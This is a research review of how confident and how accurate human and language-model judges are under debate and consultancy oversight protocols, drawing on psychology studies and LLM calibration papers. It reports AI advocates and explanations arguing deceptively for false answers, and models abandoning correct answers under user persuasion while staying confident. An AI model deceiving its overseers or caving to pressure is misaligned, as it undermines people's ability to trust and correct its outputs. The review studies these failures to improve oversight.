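Human judges became more confident under both protocols, while Claude became less confident. But Claude's accuracy fell further than its confidence, so it still ended up overconfident, and debate was no better than consultancy. When GPT-5.2, GPT-4o and two Gemini models judged debates, their average confidence changed by less than one point, while their accuracy changed by between −1.5 and +5.6 points.

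To imitate people who start with a mistaken belief, Carro and colleagues also instructed models to hold a false general view of the subject. After debates, Claude was right only 8% of the time, though its average confidence was 80%. But they had told it to answer from the assigned perspective unless the debate gave it strong reasons to change, so some of the wrong verdicts may reflect obedience more than bad judgment.

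Khan and colleagues made a more direct comparison by giving GPT-4-Turbo the same transcripts their human judges had seen. The model was overconfident in every protocol, while people reading the same debates were underconfident. In consultancies, even the model's most confident verdicts were not very accurate. Good calibration in human judges is therefore weak evidence that a model judging the same arguments will be well calibrated.

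### When one side exploits the judge's biases

Liu and colleagues tested whether rhetorical tricks can sway a judge even when an opponent can reply. Each of their 369 participants read one debate about a detective story and chose between two suspects, with a small bonus for naming the real culprit. The 68 debates covered four stories. In 64 of them, a language model had rewritten one side's arguments using one of the four tricks described earlier, such as padding or jargon. The rewriting helped the side accusing the culprit as often as the side accusing an innocent suspect.

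The tricks shifted verdicts towards the rewritten side by 8.6 percentage points (95% confidence interval 2.9 to 14.2). Estimates for individual tricks ranged from 7 to 11 points, but the study was too small to confirm any one of them. Speaking order mattered more, with judges right 63% of the time when the side accusing the real culprit spoke first and 41% when it spoke second.

When asked afterwards, only 30% of the judges of rewritten debates could say which side was biased. These judges had chosen that side 48% of the time, compared with 63% for the other judges. They were no more accurate, which makes sense because the rewritten side was right about half the time.

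Judges' confidence barely predicted their accuracy. They rated it from 1 to 7, and the 107 people who chose 6 or 7 were right less than half the time. More confident judges were somewhat more likely to have sided with the rewritten arguments, though this result was only just statistically significant (p = 0.048).

The tricks do not appear to have caused the confident mistakes. In the study's rewritten debates, 29% of judges rated their confidence at 6 or 7, the same share as in the four debates that had no tricks. Accuracy was about 52% in the rewritten debates and 51% in the others. The tricks changed which suspect people chose, but did not make them more confident or less accurate overall.

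Accuracy held steady because the tricks helped the true side as often as the false side. Outside an experiment, an advocate with a weak case may have more reason to use the tricks, and the same 8.6-point shift would then cause more errors.

### Why do confident judges do so much better in some experiments?

The five experiments differ in who judged, what they judged and how they reported their confidence.

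| Experiment | Judges | Accuracy in debate | Accuracy in consultancy | Confidence in debate | Confidence in consultancy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Michael and colleagues (human advocates) | 19 debaters and researchers | 84% | 74% | ECE 0.11; too high above 90%, too low below | ECE 0.17; too high |
| Khan and colleagues | 21 trained and selected people | 88% | 78% | Too low | Worse Brier score than in debate |
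| Rahman and colleagues | 68 people with strong views, 51 of them in debates | 70% | 60% | Brier score 0.231; too high | Brier score 0.335; too high |
| Carro and colleagues | 172 online recruits with one verdict each | 58% | 49% | 10 points above accuracy | 25 points above accuracy |
| Liu and colleagues | 369 online recruits with one verdict each | 51% | Not tested | Unrelated to accuracy | Not tested |

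Debate's advantage in accuracy is 9 or 10 points in all four comparisons, but that is little help in deciding which verdicts to trust. After a debate, verdicts that met the study's cut-off for confidence were right 94% of the time for Khan and colleagues' judges and 75% of the time for Carro and colleagues'. For Liu and colleagues' judges, confident verdicts after a debate were no more accurate than a coin flip.

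Calibration is hard to compare across the studies because they used different confidence scales. The studies by Michael and colleagues and by Khan and colleagues asked judges for the probability of each answer, while the others asked judges how confident they felt. But the difference in scales does not explain why Liu and colleagues' most confident judges were right less than half the time, because on any scale, judges who choose the highest ratings should be right more often than the rest if confidence is any guide to accuracy.

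The choice of judges explains part of the difference. Khan and colleagues' judges had weeks of practice, and Michael and colleagues' learned the right answer after every session. The online recruits in the two most recent studies gave only one verdict each, so they had no record to learn from. Comparing their confident and hesitant verdicts also means comparing confident people with hesitant people. If some people report high confidence on everything, confidence may look uninformative even when each person is more accurate on the questions where they feel more certain. Carro and colleagues' results have the same problem, but their judges' confidence was still informative.

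Difficulty probably also matters, because judges who are only guessing have no discrimination. Liu and colleagues' judges were right only about half the time, but their accuracy ranged from 72% on the easiest story to 29% on the hardest, where most accused the same innocent suspect, so they weren't all guessing. The researchers had deliberately paired each culprit with the innocent suspect whom readers of the original puzzles were most inclined to accuse. If people feel most confident when the obvious suspect looks guilty, they would be confidently right about some stories and confidently wrong about others, and averaging over the stories could hide any connection between confidence and accuracy. With only four stories, adding one easy or hard story could change the result considerably.

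The questions in the two science-fiction experiments were also ones that hurried readers tend to get wrong, but an honest advocate could often correct a false impression with a verified quotation from the story. Khan and colleagues tested how much quotations help when the judge is a model. The model's accuracy fell when advocates could only argue, and was highest when they could only quote.

Evidence seems to have mattered in the detective stories too. Participants who cited physical evidence for their verdict were right 77% of the time, compared with 46% for those who gave other reasons. In one story, about a stolen necklace, the figures were 85% and 25%. The physical clue was the marks the thief's heels left in the carpet. Many of the judges who overlooked them accused a colonel because his coat had large pockets.

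## Why does a one-sided case make people surer without making them more accurate?

People tend to base their confidence on the evidence in front of them and allow too little for evidence they haven't seen. A consultant mostly presents evidence for one answer, so its case can make a judge more confident but no more accurate, as it did in Carro and colleagues' study. Psychologists found a similar effect with human advocates decades earlier.

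### Missing arguments

Brenner, Koehler and Tversky (1996), in *On the Evaluation of One-sided Evidence*, gave students summaries of six legal disputes. In one, a drugstore manager has a union representative arrested for insisting on talking to employees on the shop floor, and the representative sues for false arrest. All the students learned from the background that the union contract let the store restrict such visits and that the store had never enforced the rule. For each dispute they then read the plaintiff's arguments, the defendant's, both or neither. A reader could have guessed most of the arguments from the background, and they added no new facts.

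The students predicted how many of 20 people who had read both sides would favour the plaintiff. They gave a range they were 90% sure contained the right number, so a narrower range meant more confidence. The researchers repeatedly reminded students given only one side that the 20 people had read both.

| Arguments read | Average prediction (votes for the plaintiff) | Average width of the 90% range | Average error |
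|---|---|---|---|
| Plaintiff's only | 12.3 | 10.5 votes | 4.4 votes |
| Defendant's only | 9.5 | 10.3 votes | 3.6 votes |
| Both | 11.3 | 11.1 votes | 3.6 votes |

Students who had read one side leaned towards it and were slightly more confident than students who had read both. They were less accurate only when they had read the plaintiff's side. But even if they had been equally accurate, their narrower ranges would not have been justified.

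The published averages also allow a rough estimate of calibration. If the errors followed a bell curve and each range was centred on the prediction, the students' 90% ranges contained the right number about 79% of the time after they read both sides' arguments, about 76% after only the defendant's, and about 67% after only the plaintiff's. All three groups were overconfident, and the plaintiff-only group was the most overconfident.

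The effect on confidence also appeared when actors playing lawyers argued two of the cases on video. People's ranges were 7.9 votes wide after hearing one side and 8.6 after hearing both, but this time the difference in accuracy was too small to be reliable.

Most students knew that missing arguments should make them less sure. When Brenner and colleagues asked a group who had read one side how they would feel after reading both, 60% said they would be more confident and 25% said less. These students were also asked, before making their predictions, whether the unseen side's arguments would be weaker or stronger than the ones they had read. Without that question, students who had read the plaintiff's side predicted 7.1 more votes for the plaintiff than students who had read the defendant's, but the gap shrank to 2.7 when the question was asked.

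On average, the students expected the unseen arguments to be only slightly weaker. So the bias seems to come mainly from not thinking about the other side, and less from underestimating it. The experiment shows that the question made predictions less biased, but not that it made students less confident.

Koriat, Lichtenstein and Fischhoff (1980), in *Reasons for Confidence*, found a related effect when people answered ordinary questions without an advocate. People chose an answer, then wrote a reason supporting it, a reason contradicting it, or one of each. Only writing contradicting reasons brought their confidence closer to their accuracy. The results also suggested that confidence depends on how much evidence people can find for the answer they have chosen. A consultant adds to that evidence, while an opponent in a debate supplies reasons against that answer. Consistent with this, judges'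 Brier scores in Rahman and colleagues' study worsened during consultancies and improved during debates.

More information can raise or lower confidence, depending on whether it agrees with the information a person already has. Brenner and colleagues cite an experiment by Oskamp in which people received increasing amounts of consistent information about a case. Their confidence grew while their accuracy stayed about the same. In studies by Peterson and Pitz, people were generally less sure how many games a baseball team would win when they received conflicting information about it, such as that it had good pitching but poor hitting.

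### Strength and weight of evidence

In *The Weighing of Evidence and the Determinants of Confidence* (1992), Griffin and Tversky offer a more general explanation, arguing that people pay too much attention to the strength of evidence and too little to its weight. Strength is how strongly the evidence points to one conclusion, and weight is how reliable it is. A glowing letter of recommendation from someone who barely knows the candidate has high strength and low weight.

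A draft of the paper, in Tversky's report *Decision Under Conflict* (1990), describes a test with 16 students. The students imagined spinning a coin that lands on one side three times out of five, without knowing which side. They then saw the results of some spins and gave the probability that the coin favoured heads.

| Spins | Heads | Tails | Correct probability | Students' median answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
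| 3 | 3 | 0 | 77% | 85% |
| 5 | 4 | 1 | 77% | 80% |
| 9 | 6 | 3 | 77% | 67% |
| 17 | 10 | 7 | 77% | 59.5% |

Each head multiplies the odds that the coin favours heads by 1.5 (0.6/0.4), and each tail divides them by 1.5. Only the difference between the number of heads and tails matters. It is three in every row, so the odds are always 1.5³, or about 3.4 to 1. But the students responded mainly to the proportion of heads. Over all 12 samples they saw, strength affected their answers nearly six times as much as weight, although the two should have counted equally.

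A one-sided case is like three heads in three spins, because all the evidence points the same way but there isn't much of it. It is also less trustworthy than the coin sample, because the advocate has chosen which evidence to report. A debate is more like ten heads and seven tails. That may be why Khan and colleagues' judges were underconfident after debates. It can't be the whole explanation, because judges in the studies by Rahman and colleagues and by Carro and colleagues were still overconfident after debates.

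People also tend to ask how well the evidence fits one explanation without asking how well it fits the alternative. In another of the draft's experiments, 50 students saw the results of 12 spins and estimated the chance that they came from a coin that lands heads 60% of the time. The only alternative was sometimes a fair coin and sometimes a coin that lands heads 25% of the time. Nine heads make the 60% coin 72% likely in the first case and 99.8% likely in the second. The students' median answers were 75% and 80%, so they barely took the alternative into account.

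With the fair coin as the alternative, the students were only slightly overconfident. The same habit could do more harm in a consultancy. If three quotations fit both a false answer and the true answer perfectly, they are no evidence for either, but a judge who considers only the consultant's answer would still find them convincing.

A judge who knows how often a consultant argues for false answers also has to combine that knowledge with the argument. A version of the coin task suggests people do this badly. Before any spins, the experimenters told 40 students how likely the coin was to favour heads. If that chance was 10%, seven heads in ten spins should have raised it to 36%, but the median answer was 60%. If it was 90%, the same spins should have raised it to 98%, but the median answer was 85%. The students took the starting chance into account but gave it too little weight.

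Meeting someone briefly can have a similar effect, because it can give a strong impression based on little information. In another experiment in the draft, students interviewed a stranger for five minutes, then predicted how they and the stranger would play a game in which players could cooperate or try to exploit each other. They were 83% confident in their predictions about the stranger, but were right 68% of the time. They were 84% confident in their predictions about themselves and were right 81% of the time.

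Nelson, Bloomfield and colleagues (2001) showed in *The Effect of Information Strength and Weight on Behavior in Financial Markets* that the strength and weight of information also affect confidence, trading and prices in laboratory markets.

### Confidence in spotting lies

When people judge whether someone is lying, their confidence is almost unrelated to whether they are right. In *Accuracy of Deception Judgments*, Bond and DePaulo (2006) combined results from 206 documents covering more than 24,000 judges, who had no special training or equipment. On average, the judges were right 54% of the time, recognising 61% of true statements but only 47% of lies.

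In *The accuracy-confidence correlation in the detection of deception*, DePaulo, Charlton and colleagues (1997) found an average correlation of 0.04 between confidence and accuracy across 18 samples, not reliably different from zero. Judges were more confident when they believed a statement than when they didn't, whether or not it was true. An overseer with the same tendency would be most confident about the claims it accepts, so the false claims it accepts would be less likely to reach a human reviewer.

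The correlation is low partly because people were often guessing. *(In)Accuracy of Adults' Deception Detection in Children Equal to Chance* combined 45 experiments in which adults judged children's statements. These adults were also right 54% of the time, but their confidence had a small positive correlation with their accuracy.

Some of this probably applies to written arguments, because reading instead of listening doesn't seem to make lies much easier or harder to detect. Bond and DePaulo found no significant difference in accuracy between people who read a transcript, heard a recording or watched a video with sound. People who watched silent video were the least accurate.

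But deciding whether a speaker is lying is different from deciding whether a claim is true. People in the lie-detection studies had to judge a stranger from a short encounter. Judges in the science-fiction experiments had verified quotations, and many could ask questions or compare two opposing accounts. These judges were right far more often, and in Khan and colleagues' study confident verdicts were especially reliable. The lie-detection results are most relevant when a judge can't check anything and has to rely on how sincere an argument sounds.

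### Explanations and confidence from an AI

An explanation can make an AI's answer more convincing without making it more likely to be right. In *What Large Language Models Know and What People Think They Know* (2025), Steyvers and colleagues found that longer explanations made people more confident in a language model's answers even when the extra length did not improve accuracy. Danry and colleagues found that deceptive AI explanations, which argued for false verdicts on news headlines, were more persuasive than honest ones. They also increased belief in false headlines more than a false verdict alone did, though people found them less credible when the reasoning didn't support the verdict.

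An AI can also affect people's confidence without giving any argument. Li, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *As Confidence Aligns*, asked 270 people in the United States to predict whether someone earned more than $50,000 a year from details such as age and occupation. Each person made 40 predictions alone, then 40 alongside an AI, then 40 alone. The AI was right 80% of the time and displayed an average confidence of 80.4%.

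People gave their own answer and confidence on each question before they saw the AI's. Their average confidence still moved closer to 80.4% while they worked with the AI, and stayed closer afterwards. The accuracy of their own predictions, about 64%, did not change reliably.

The effect on calibration depended on whether a person was less or more confident than the AI. While working with the AI, 201 of the 270 people were overconfident but less confident than it was, and those whose confidence was closer to the AI's tended to be worse calibrated. Another 25 people were overconfident and more confident than the AI, and those closer to its confidence tended to be better calibrated.

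Before working with the AI, more accurate people tended to be slightly more confident, with a correlation of 0.17. During and after the collaboration, there was no reliable link between accuracy and confidence, so people's confidence became a less useful guide to whose judgment to trust.

Everyone in the experiment worked with the AI, so there was no comparison group to show how much confidence would have changed with practice alone. But practice doesn't easily explain why some of the most confident people became less confident.

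### When is the extra confidence justified?

An increase in confidence is justified if accuracy rises with it. *It Matters How You Say It* (Sabouri, Saghi and colleagues, 2026) measured confidence and accuracy separately for eight styles of written advice. The 98 participants judged whether 40 factual claims were true and rated themselves unsure, somewhat sure or very sure. They could then ask for advice and revise both their judgment and their confidence rating. The researchers had prepared the advice from evidence that settled each claim.

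| Style of advice | Confidence | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| The key evidence, stated directly | Rose | Rose |
| A step-by-step explanation | Rose | Rose |
| Evidence mixed with obvious absurdities | Rose | Rose |
| Evidence with important details removed or distorted | Rose | Rose |
| A misleading interpretation | Rose | Rose |
| Evidence with distracting details | Rose | No reliable change |
| Evidence followed by competing interpretations | Rose | No reliable change |
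| Probing questions | Rose | No reliable change |

Average accuracy rose from 56% to 72%, so at least some of the extra confidence was justified. The clearest exception was advice in the form of probing questions. For the claim that Phil Knight founded the shoe company ASICS, the question was how Nike and ASICS were connected, which helps only someone who already knows something about the two companies. Accuracy may have improved for the styles with distracting details or competing interpretations, but by too little for the study to confirm.

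The apparent benefit of misleading advice calls for more caution. Twenty-six of the 40 claims were false, so any advice that made people more sceptical would have raised their accuracy, even if they became no better at telling true claims from false ones. Sabouri and colleagues also used only five claims for each style. Because they didn't measure confidence as a probability, the study can't show whether people ended up overconfident.

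One-sided arguments don't mislead everyone. GPT-4 seldom fooled the judges in Michael and colleagues' consultancies. In Brenner and colleagues' legal cases, reading only one side had little effect on predictions when one side's arguments were clearly more persuasive. The effect was largest when both sides had strong arguments, which is also when a judge most needs to hear the other side.

Feedback seems to help people keep their confidence in line with their accuracy. Some of Li, Yang and colleagues' participants learned after each question whether they had been right. Their confidence moved less towards the AI's than other participants' did, and when they later worked alone, it was not reliably closer to the AI's than at the start. Tversky's report mentions weather forecasters, who soon find out whether it rained, as an exception to experts' usual overconfidence.

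People may also assess their overall record more realistically than their individual answers. Studies cited in the same report found that overconfidence shrinks greatly or disappears when people estimate how often they are right overall, instead of how likely each answer is to be right. A judge who is 90% sure of each of 20 verdicts, which implies 18 correct ones, might still guess that only 14 are right.

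## How well calibrated are language models when nobody is arguing with them?

Language models are usually overconfident on hard questions, even when nobody is trying to mislead them. The gap between confidence and accuracy ranges from about one percentage point to more than 50, depending on the model, the task and how researchers measure confidence. An experiment on how argument affects a judge's calibration therefore needs a baseline without argument, using the same judge, similar questions and the same method of measuring confidence.

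### Four ways to obtain a model's confidence

Suppose a model must decide whether answer A or B is right. The table shows four ways to get a confidence level from it, using invented numbers.

| Method | What the researcher does | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Token probabilities | Reads the probabilities the model gives to "A" and "B" as its next word | 0.66 and 0.09, which rescale to 88% and 12% |
| Stated confidence | Asks for a number along with the verdict | "A, 95%" |
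| Repeated sampling | Asks the same question ten times, with some randomness, and counts the verdicts | A in seven runs out of ten, so 70% |
| Trained probe or head | Trains a small add-on to predict from the model's internal activity whether its answer is right | 62% |

*Calibration as a First-Class Criterion in LLM Evaluation* (2026) points out that a model can have well-calibrated token probabilities and poorly calibrated stated confidence, or the reverse, so the methods are not interchangeable. The two can also move in opposite directions. When Tran (2026), in *Not One Belief*, asked models the same question again without giving them new information, the stated confidence of one small model, Qwen2.5-7B, fell, while the probability it gave to its answer often rose.

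Reading token probabilities takes no extra computation, but many companies don't release them. They are also a poor measure of confidence once a model has reasoned in writing, because if the reasoning ends by naming C, the model will almost certainly write C next, however weak the reasoning was, as Michael, BenShushan and colleagues (2026) note in *Confidence Calibration in Large Language Models*. Even without written reasoning, the probabilities can be much too high. In *Calibration and Conformal Prediction for Medical Question Answering in Arabic and English* (2026), a Qwen model put more than 99% on its chosen answer for 69% of the English questions, and only 66% of those answers were right.

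Stated confidence works with any model, but the numbers are often round. Repeated sampling measures consistency, so a model that makes the same mistake every time looks certain. Probes need access to the model's internals and questions with known answers. In *Future Confidence Distillation in Large Language Models* (2026), the best probes did better than the same models' stated confidence, which suggests that the models contain information about their own errors that isn't reflected in the confidence they state.

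### How post-training changed the picture

In *Language Models (Mostly) Know What They Know*, Kadavath, Conerly and colleagues (2022) showed a model its own proposed answer, asked whether the answer was true, and used the probability of the word "True" as the model's confidence. According to Tran, this confidence was fairly well calibrated for large models on many tasks.

OpenAI's GPT-4 report (2023) showed that post-training, which teaches a model to follow instructions and give answers people like, can damage calibration. After pre-training, when the model had only learned to predict text, its token probabilities closely matched its accuracy on multiple-choice exam questions. They matched less well after post-training. One likely reason is that pre-training uses the log score, which rewards accurate probabilities, while people's ratings may reward an answer for sounding sure.

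Researchers then studied the confidence levels that models state as numbers. Katherine Tian and colleagues found in *Just Ask for Calibration* (2023) that these numbers could be better calibrated than token probabilities in models trained on human feedback. Xiong and colleagues found in *Can LLMs Express Their Uncertainty?* that the stated numbers were still often too high. ffrench-Constant, Huang and colleagues (2026) note in *ConfidenceBench* that calibration tended to improve as models became more capable.

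### Language models as judges

Tian and colleagues, who proposed the TH-Score, tested 14 models as judges on JudgeBench, which contains 350 pairs of answers to questions about knowledge, reasoning, mathematics and coding. In each pair, one answer is right and the other has a subtle error. The researchers measured each judge's stated confidence, its agreement across ten runs and, for eight models, its token probabilities. The table gives the accuracy of seven judges when they stated their confidence, and their ECE under each method.

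| Judge | Accuracy | ECE, stated | ECE, ten runs | ECE, token probabilities |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1-0528 | 77% | 0.12 | 0.07 | 0.07 |
| o3-mini | 74% | 0.16 | 0.18 | – |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 64% | 0.18 | 0.35 | – |
| GPT-4.1 | 63% | 0.26 | 0.35 | 0.34 |
| GPT-4.1-mini | 56% | 0.33 | 0.42 | 0.43 |
| GPT-4o | 50% | 0.39 | 0.47 | 0.45 |
| GPT-4.1-nano | 27% | 0.57 | 0.67 | 0.66 |

Across all 14 judges, the ECE of stated confidence ranged from 0.12 to 0.74. The upper end is doubtful because some judges scored well below the 50% a coin flip would get. GPT-4.1-nano got 27% of the questions right, and Mistral-Nemo, the worst judge, got 20%. Tian and colleagues don't explain these scores. If they counted unusable replies as errors, for example, the weakest judges' calibration would look worse than it was. The eight judges that beat a coin flip had ECEs between 0.12 and 0.33.

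Smaller models were less accurate but not much less confident. Across the three sizes of GPT-4.1, from largest to smallest, accuracy fell from 63% to 56% to 27%. If nearly all of the calibration error was overconfidence, average confidence fell only from about 90% to 88% to 84%.

Calibration also depended on the method. Sampling ten times lowered DeepSeek-R1's ECE but almost doubled Claude Sonnet 4's. DeepSeek-R1 reasons at length before answering, so its runs probably disagree more when a question is hard, whereas a model that answers directly may repeat the same mistake ten times. Taking the majority verdict also raised DeepSeek-R1's accuracy to 85%, which by itself would narrow the gap between its confidence and its accuracy.

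Overconfidence was common near the top of the scale, where a deferral rule would accept verdicts without review. GPT-4.1 reported confidence within ten points of either end of the scale for 38% of its verdicts, and 83% of those were right. Another 36% were in the next five points in from each end, and the published figures imply that only 54% of those were right. These counts include any verdicts at the bottom of the scale, but a judge choosing between two answers has little reason to report confidence that low. Verdicts with a stated confidence between 85% and 90% were therefore right barely more often than chance.

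### Harder questions and newer models

Language models' confidence changes less with difficulty than their accuracy does. Michael, BenShushan and colleagues tested 11 models, most of them from 2024 and 2025, in a study with a preregistered analysis. The models averaged 88% confidence and 79% accuracy. They were overconfident on logic puzzles and mostly underconfident on easier science and reading questions.

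One task varied difficulty by changing only how close a guess had to be. Given a person's sex and an age the person had already reached, the models guessed the age at which the person would die and gave a probability that the guess was within a set number of years. The researchers calculated the true probability from US life tables. When the guess had to be within one year, the models' average confidence was 34% and the true probability was 10%. When it had to be within 20 years, the models were underconfident, with an average confidence of 81% and a true probability of 92%.

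In the task most like oversight, the models read an answer someone else had supplied and gave the probability that it was right. About half of the answers were deliberately false. The models' probabilities were too high on average, even though no one was arguing for the answers.

The best models of early 2026 did better on a test by ffrench-Constant and colleagues, who gave 15 models 200 unpublished four-choice questions. A quarter of the questions were unanswerable to anyone who hadn't seen a particular object or event. Guessing at random and reporting 25% confidence would give a Brier score of 0.1875. Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro both scored 0.103, about the same as a person with internet access and one minute per question (0.105). Five models did worse than random guessing, and the worst, Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite, scored 0.367 although it was one of the newest.

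Filling gaps in proofs was harder. In *Stress-Testing the Reasoning Competence of LLMs With Proofs Under Minimal Formalism* (2026), the three best-calibrated models had ECEs of 0.12 or 0.13. They differed more at the highest of the five confidence levels, where GPT-5.2's error was under one percentage point and Gemini 3.1's was 12 points.

Later models still differ greatly. Sánchez (2026), in *Clean Scores, Buried Evidence, and Confident Wrong*, asked models 41 questions about a set of financial documents, three times each. With only the relevant documents available, GPT-5.6 Sol gave all 123 of its answers at 90% confidence or more. Its average confidence was 98.5%, and 83% of the answers were right. Claude Fable 5 gave 97 answers at that level, with average confidence and accuracy both near 95%. When Sánchez added irrelevant documents, the accuracy of Fable 5's answers at that level fell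 to 89%, while their average confidence was still 93.5%. The measured gaps between confidence and accuracy are probably somewhat too large, because the automatic grader marked some correct answers wrong. Still, a reviewer would get almost no help from GPT-5.6 Sol's confidence in choosing which answers to check.

The gap was much larger in a test on research mathematics. In *Does a Frontier Large Language Model Know What It Can Solve?*, Khaitan, Ortega and colleagues (2026) had GPT-5.6 Sol Ultra list open conjectures it estimated it had at least a 50% chance of settling, with a probability for each. For the 87 that were clearly stated and still open, its predictions averaged 62%, but it solved nine (10%). Letting the model choose the problems doesn't explain the gap, because a calibrated model's predictions would still match its success rate on average among problems it rated at 50% or higher.

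The forecasts were still useful for ranking the problems. The model solved 24% of the 17 problems it had given at least a 75% chance of solving, and 7% of the rest. However, the model was predicting its future success, whereas a judge has to rate its confidence in a verdict it has already reached.

### Confidence before and after reasoning

*CALIBER* (2026) distinguishes a model's confidence before reasoning, which estimates whether it can solve this kind of question, from its confidence after reasoning, which estimates whether its particular answer is right. The second estimate should be better because reasoning gives the model more information.

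Language models are often better calibrated when they reason before answering. In the life-expectancy task, models that reason at length had an average expected calibration error of 0.04, compared with 0.15 for ordinary chat models, although the two groups' guesses were about equally good. GPT-5's Brier score on ConfidenceBench improved from 0.141 at low reasoning effort to 0.117 at the standard setting, but high effort brought no further gain (0.121). *Future Confidence Distillation in Large Language Models* found the largest improvements in mathematics.

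Reasoning can also make a model more sure of a mistake. In *Beyond Calibration* (2026), Claude Sonnet 4.6 rated its confidence on logic problems before and after solving them. Its expected calibration error rose from 0.34 to 0.47, and the area under the ROC curve fell from 0.77 to 0.70. A long chain of reasoning resembles a one-sided case the model has written for itself, which may be why it sometimes affects the model the way a consultant's argument affects people.

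### What does a stated number measure?

A model's stated confidence may reflect how ready it is to stand by an answer more than how likely the answer is to be right. Kumaran, a researcher at Google DeepMind, tested this in *Reported Confidence in LLMs Tracks Commitment More Than Correctness* (2026). A model answered a question and rated its confidence. In a later step that the first prompt hadn't mentioned, the model saw its answer again and chose whether to give that answer to a user or say "I don't know".

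Across eight models and four sets of questions, stated confidence predicted this choice better than it predicted whether the answer was right, with an area under the ROC curve that was 0.16 higher on average. Token probabilities showed no reliable difference between the two.

This gap could arise even if confidence were only a noisy estimate of correctness, because confidence will predict the choice very well in any model that withholds every answer below some confidence cut-off. So Kumaran took the four models that answered without reasoning and removed the part of their stated confidence that token probabilities could account for. The remainder still predicted the choice (a median area of 0.64) but predicted correctness no better than chance (0.49). In one of the models, Gemma 4, a probe applied just after the answer predicted the later choice with an area of about 0.94, but correctness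 with an area of only 0.66.

The test depends on token probabilities being a good guide to the evidence behind an answer, which is less true of reasoning models. In four of seven comparisons on those models, stated confidence separated right answers from wrong ones better than token probabilities did, so it may still be the best signal available. But asking a judge whether it wants to defer adds little to asking how confident it is, if both answers depend on the same readiness to commit.

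A confidence figure also has to refer to a definite claim. Desai, Bölöni-Turgut and colleagues (2026), in *Frontier models need only one text to unmask its human or AI author*, asked Claude Opus 5.5 which AI model had written a text. For texts from Anthropic, OpenAI and Google, its confidence that it had named the exact model was usually below 50%. That would be much too low as confidence in the company, which it named correctly 98% of the time. It was still much too high for the exact model, which Opus 5.5 got right for only 5% of the English opinion pieces in a set that also included other companies' models.

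### Training for calibrated reports

Developers usually train reasoning models by rewarding right answers. This gives a model no reason to report doubt, because a lucky guess earns as much as a well-founded answer and a confident mistake costs no more than a hesitant one. Damani and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Binary Rewards*, add the Brier penalty to the reward:

Reward = y − (c − y)²

Here y is 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one, and c is the stated confidence. A right answer at 90% confidence scores 0.99, a wrong one at 90% scores −0.81, and a wrong one at 20% scores −0.04. The first term doesn't depend on the stated confidence, so a model still gets its highest average score by reporting its true chance p of being right. That average is p², so it rises as the model's answers become more accurate.

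*The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) explains that the log score would not work in the same way because its penalty has no upper limit. An honest report on an answer with a 50% chance of being right would earn 0.5 − 0.69, or −0.19, on average. A model could earn zero instead by giving an answer that was certain to be wrong and reporting 0% confidence.

Damani and colleagues report that their reward improved both calibration and accuracy. However, stated confidence numbers still tend to cluster. If a model almost always writes "95%", it rarely writes "60%", so training rarely reinforces the lower number even when it would earn a higher reward. *On the Pitfalls of Verbalized Confidence Priors for Calibrating Large Reasoning Models* (2026) addresses this by first training the model to use a wider range of numbers. *Beyond Verbalized Confidence* (2026) replaces the written number with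 a trained readout, which training can adjust directly.

A dedicated readout can be well calibrated. *GLiDE* (2026) reports that its decision model, trained on the outputs of larger reasoning models, had an average confidence of 82.6% and an accuracy of 81.5%. Nine other models were overconfident by 2.5 to 10.5 percentage points on the same questions. GLiDE gave 56% of its answers with more than 90% confidence, and 97.4% of those were right. Its expected calibration error was 0.018 on language tasks and 0.075 on knowledge questions.

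All these methods need training questions with known answers, so they help an overseer only if the calibration carries over to questions whose answers nobody can check.

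## What does argument do to a language-model judge's confidence?

Argument can leave a language model far more confident than its accuracy justifies, often because its accuracy falls but its confidence doesn't. The clearest measurements come from small models defending their own answers. Studies of models that judge other systems' arguments mostly report whether verdicts changed, which is not enough to show miscalibration. A judge that switches from a right answer to a wrong one has lost accuracy, but it may still be calibrated if its confidence drops from 90% to 50% as it switches.

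### Persuading a model to change its answer

In *Confidence Should Be Calibrated More Than One Turn Deep*, Zhang, Li and colleagues (2026) asked three open models factual questions, then replied to each answer with a message urging the model to reconsider. They drew the messages at random from a set using various persuasive strategies. The table shows the expected calibration error (ECE) on trivia questions before and after the first such message. "Likelihood" is the average probability the model gives to the words of its answer, and "P(True)" is the probability it gives to "true" when asked whether its answer is true.

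| Model | Likelihood | Stated confidence | P(True) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 0.06 → 0.26 | 0.22 → 0.42 | 0.23 → 0.32 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 0.24 → 0.33 | 0.44 → 0.58 | 0.31 → 0.38 |
| Gemma-2-9B | 0.10 → 0.15 | 0.26 → 0.31 | 0.26 → 0.27 |

Every figure in the table got worse, though Gemma's changed much less than the others. Llama's likelihood was well calibrated before the message and badly overconfident after it. The ECE of its likelihood also rose by 0.14 on a set of science questions and by about 0.11 on a set of questions people had typed into Google.

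A rise in confidence did not mean the model had found a better answer. In an average of 24% of the conversations where Llama's likelihood rose, its answer went from right to wrong. Changes from right to wrong were also far more common than the reverse.

Much of the overconfidence seems to come from measuring confidence with the persuasive message still in the context. Zhang and colleagues also calculated the likelihood of each second answer given only the original question. Measured this way, Llama's ECE after persuasion was 0.08, about the same as before. The message makes any answer that fits it more likely, whether or not the answer is true. When the message is removed, the model again assigns a low likelihood to a wrong answer it adopted under pressure.

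### Confidence signals that move apart

The effect of persuasion on calibration also depends on which confidence signal the researcher measures. Tran tracked four signals in the same conversations. In each conversation, Qwen2.5-7B answered a trivia question, then a user disputed the answer and proposed a plausible wrong one. The fourth signal came from a probe trained on the model's first answers and then left unchanged. The table covers 195 questions.

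| Signal | ECE | Area under the ROC curve |
|---|---|---|
| Stated confidence | 0.50 → 0.38 | 0.56 → 0.73 |
| Likelihood | 0.23 → 0.41 | 0.85 → 0.63 |
| Probe | 0.12 → 0.26 | 0.85 → 0.65 |
| P(True) | 0.22 → 0.20 | 0.85 → 0.86 |

The model's accuracy fell from 59% to 44% under persuasion. For the same answers, persuasion appears to ruin the model's calibration when confidence is measured only by likelihood, but to do no harm when it is measured only by P(True).

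Likelihood rose by only about two percentage points on average while accuracy fell by 15, so it became overconfident mainly because accuracy dropped. P(True) was more useful to an overseer. On the questions where the user talked the model out of a right answer, P(True) fell by an average of 0.85, which would have strongly warned a reviewer who asked the model whether its new answer was true.

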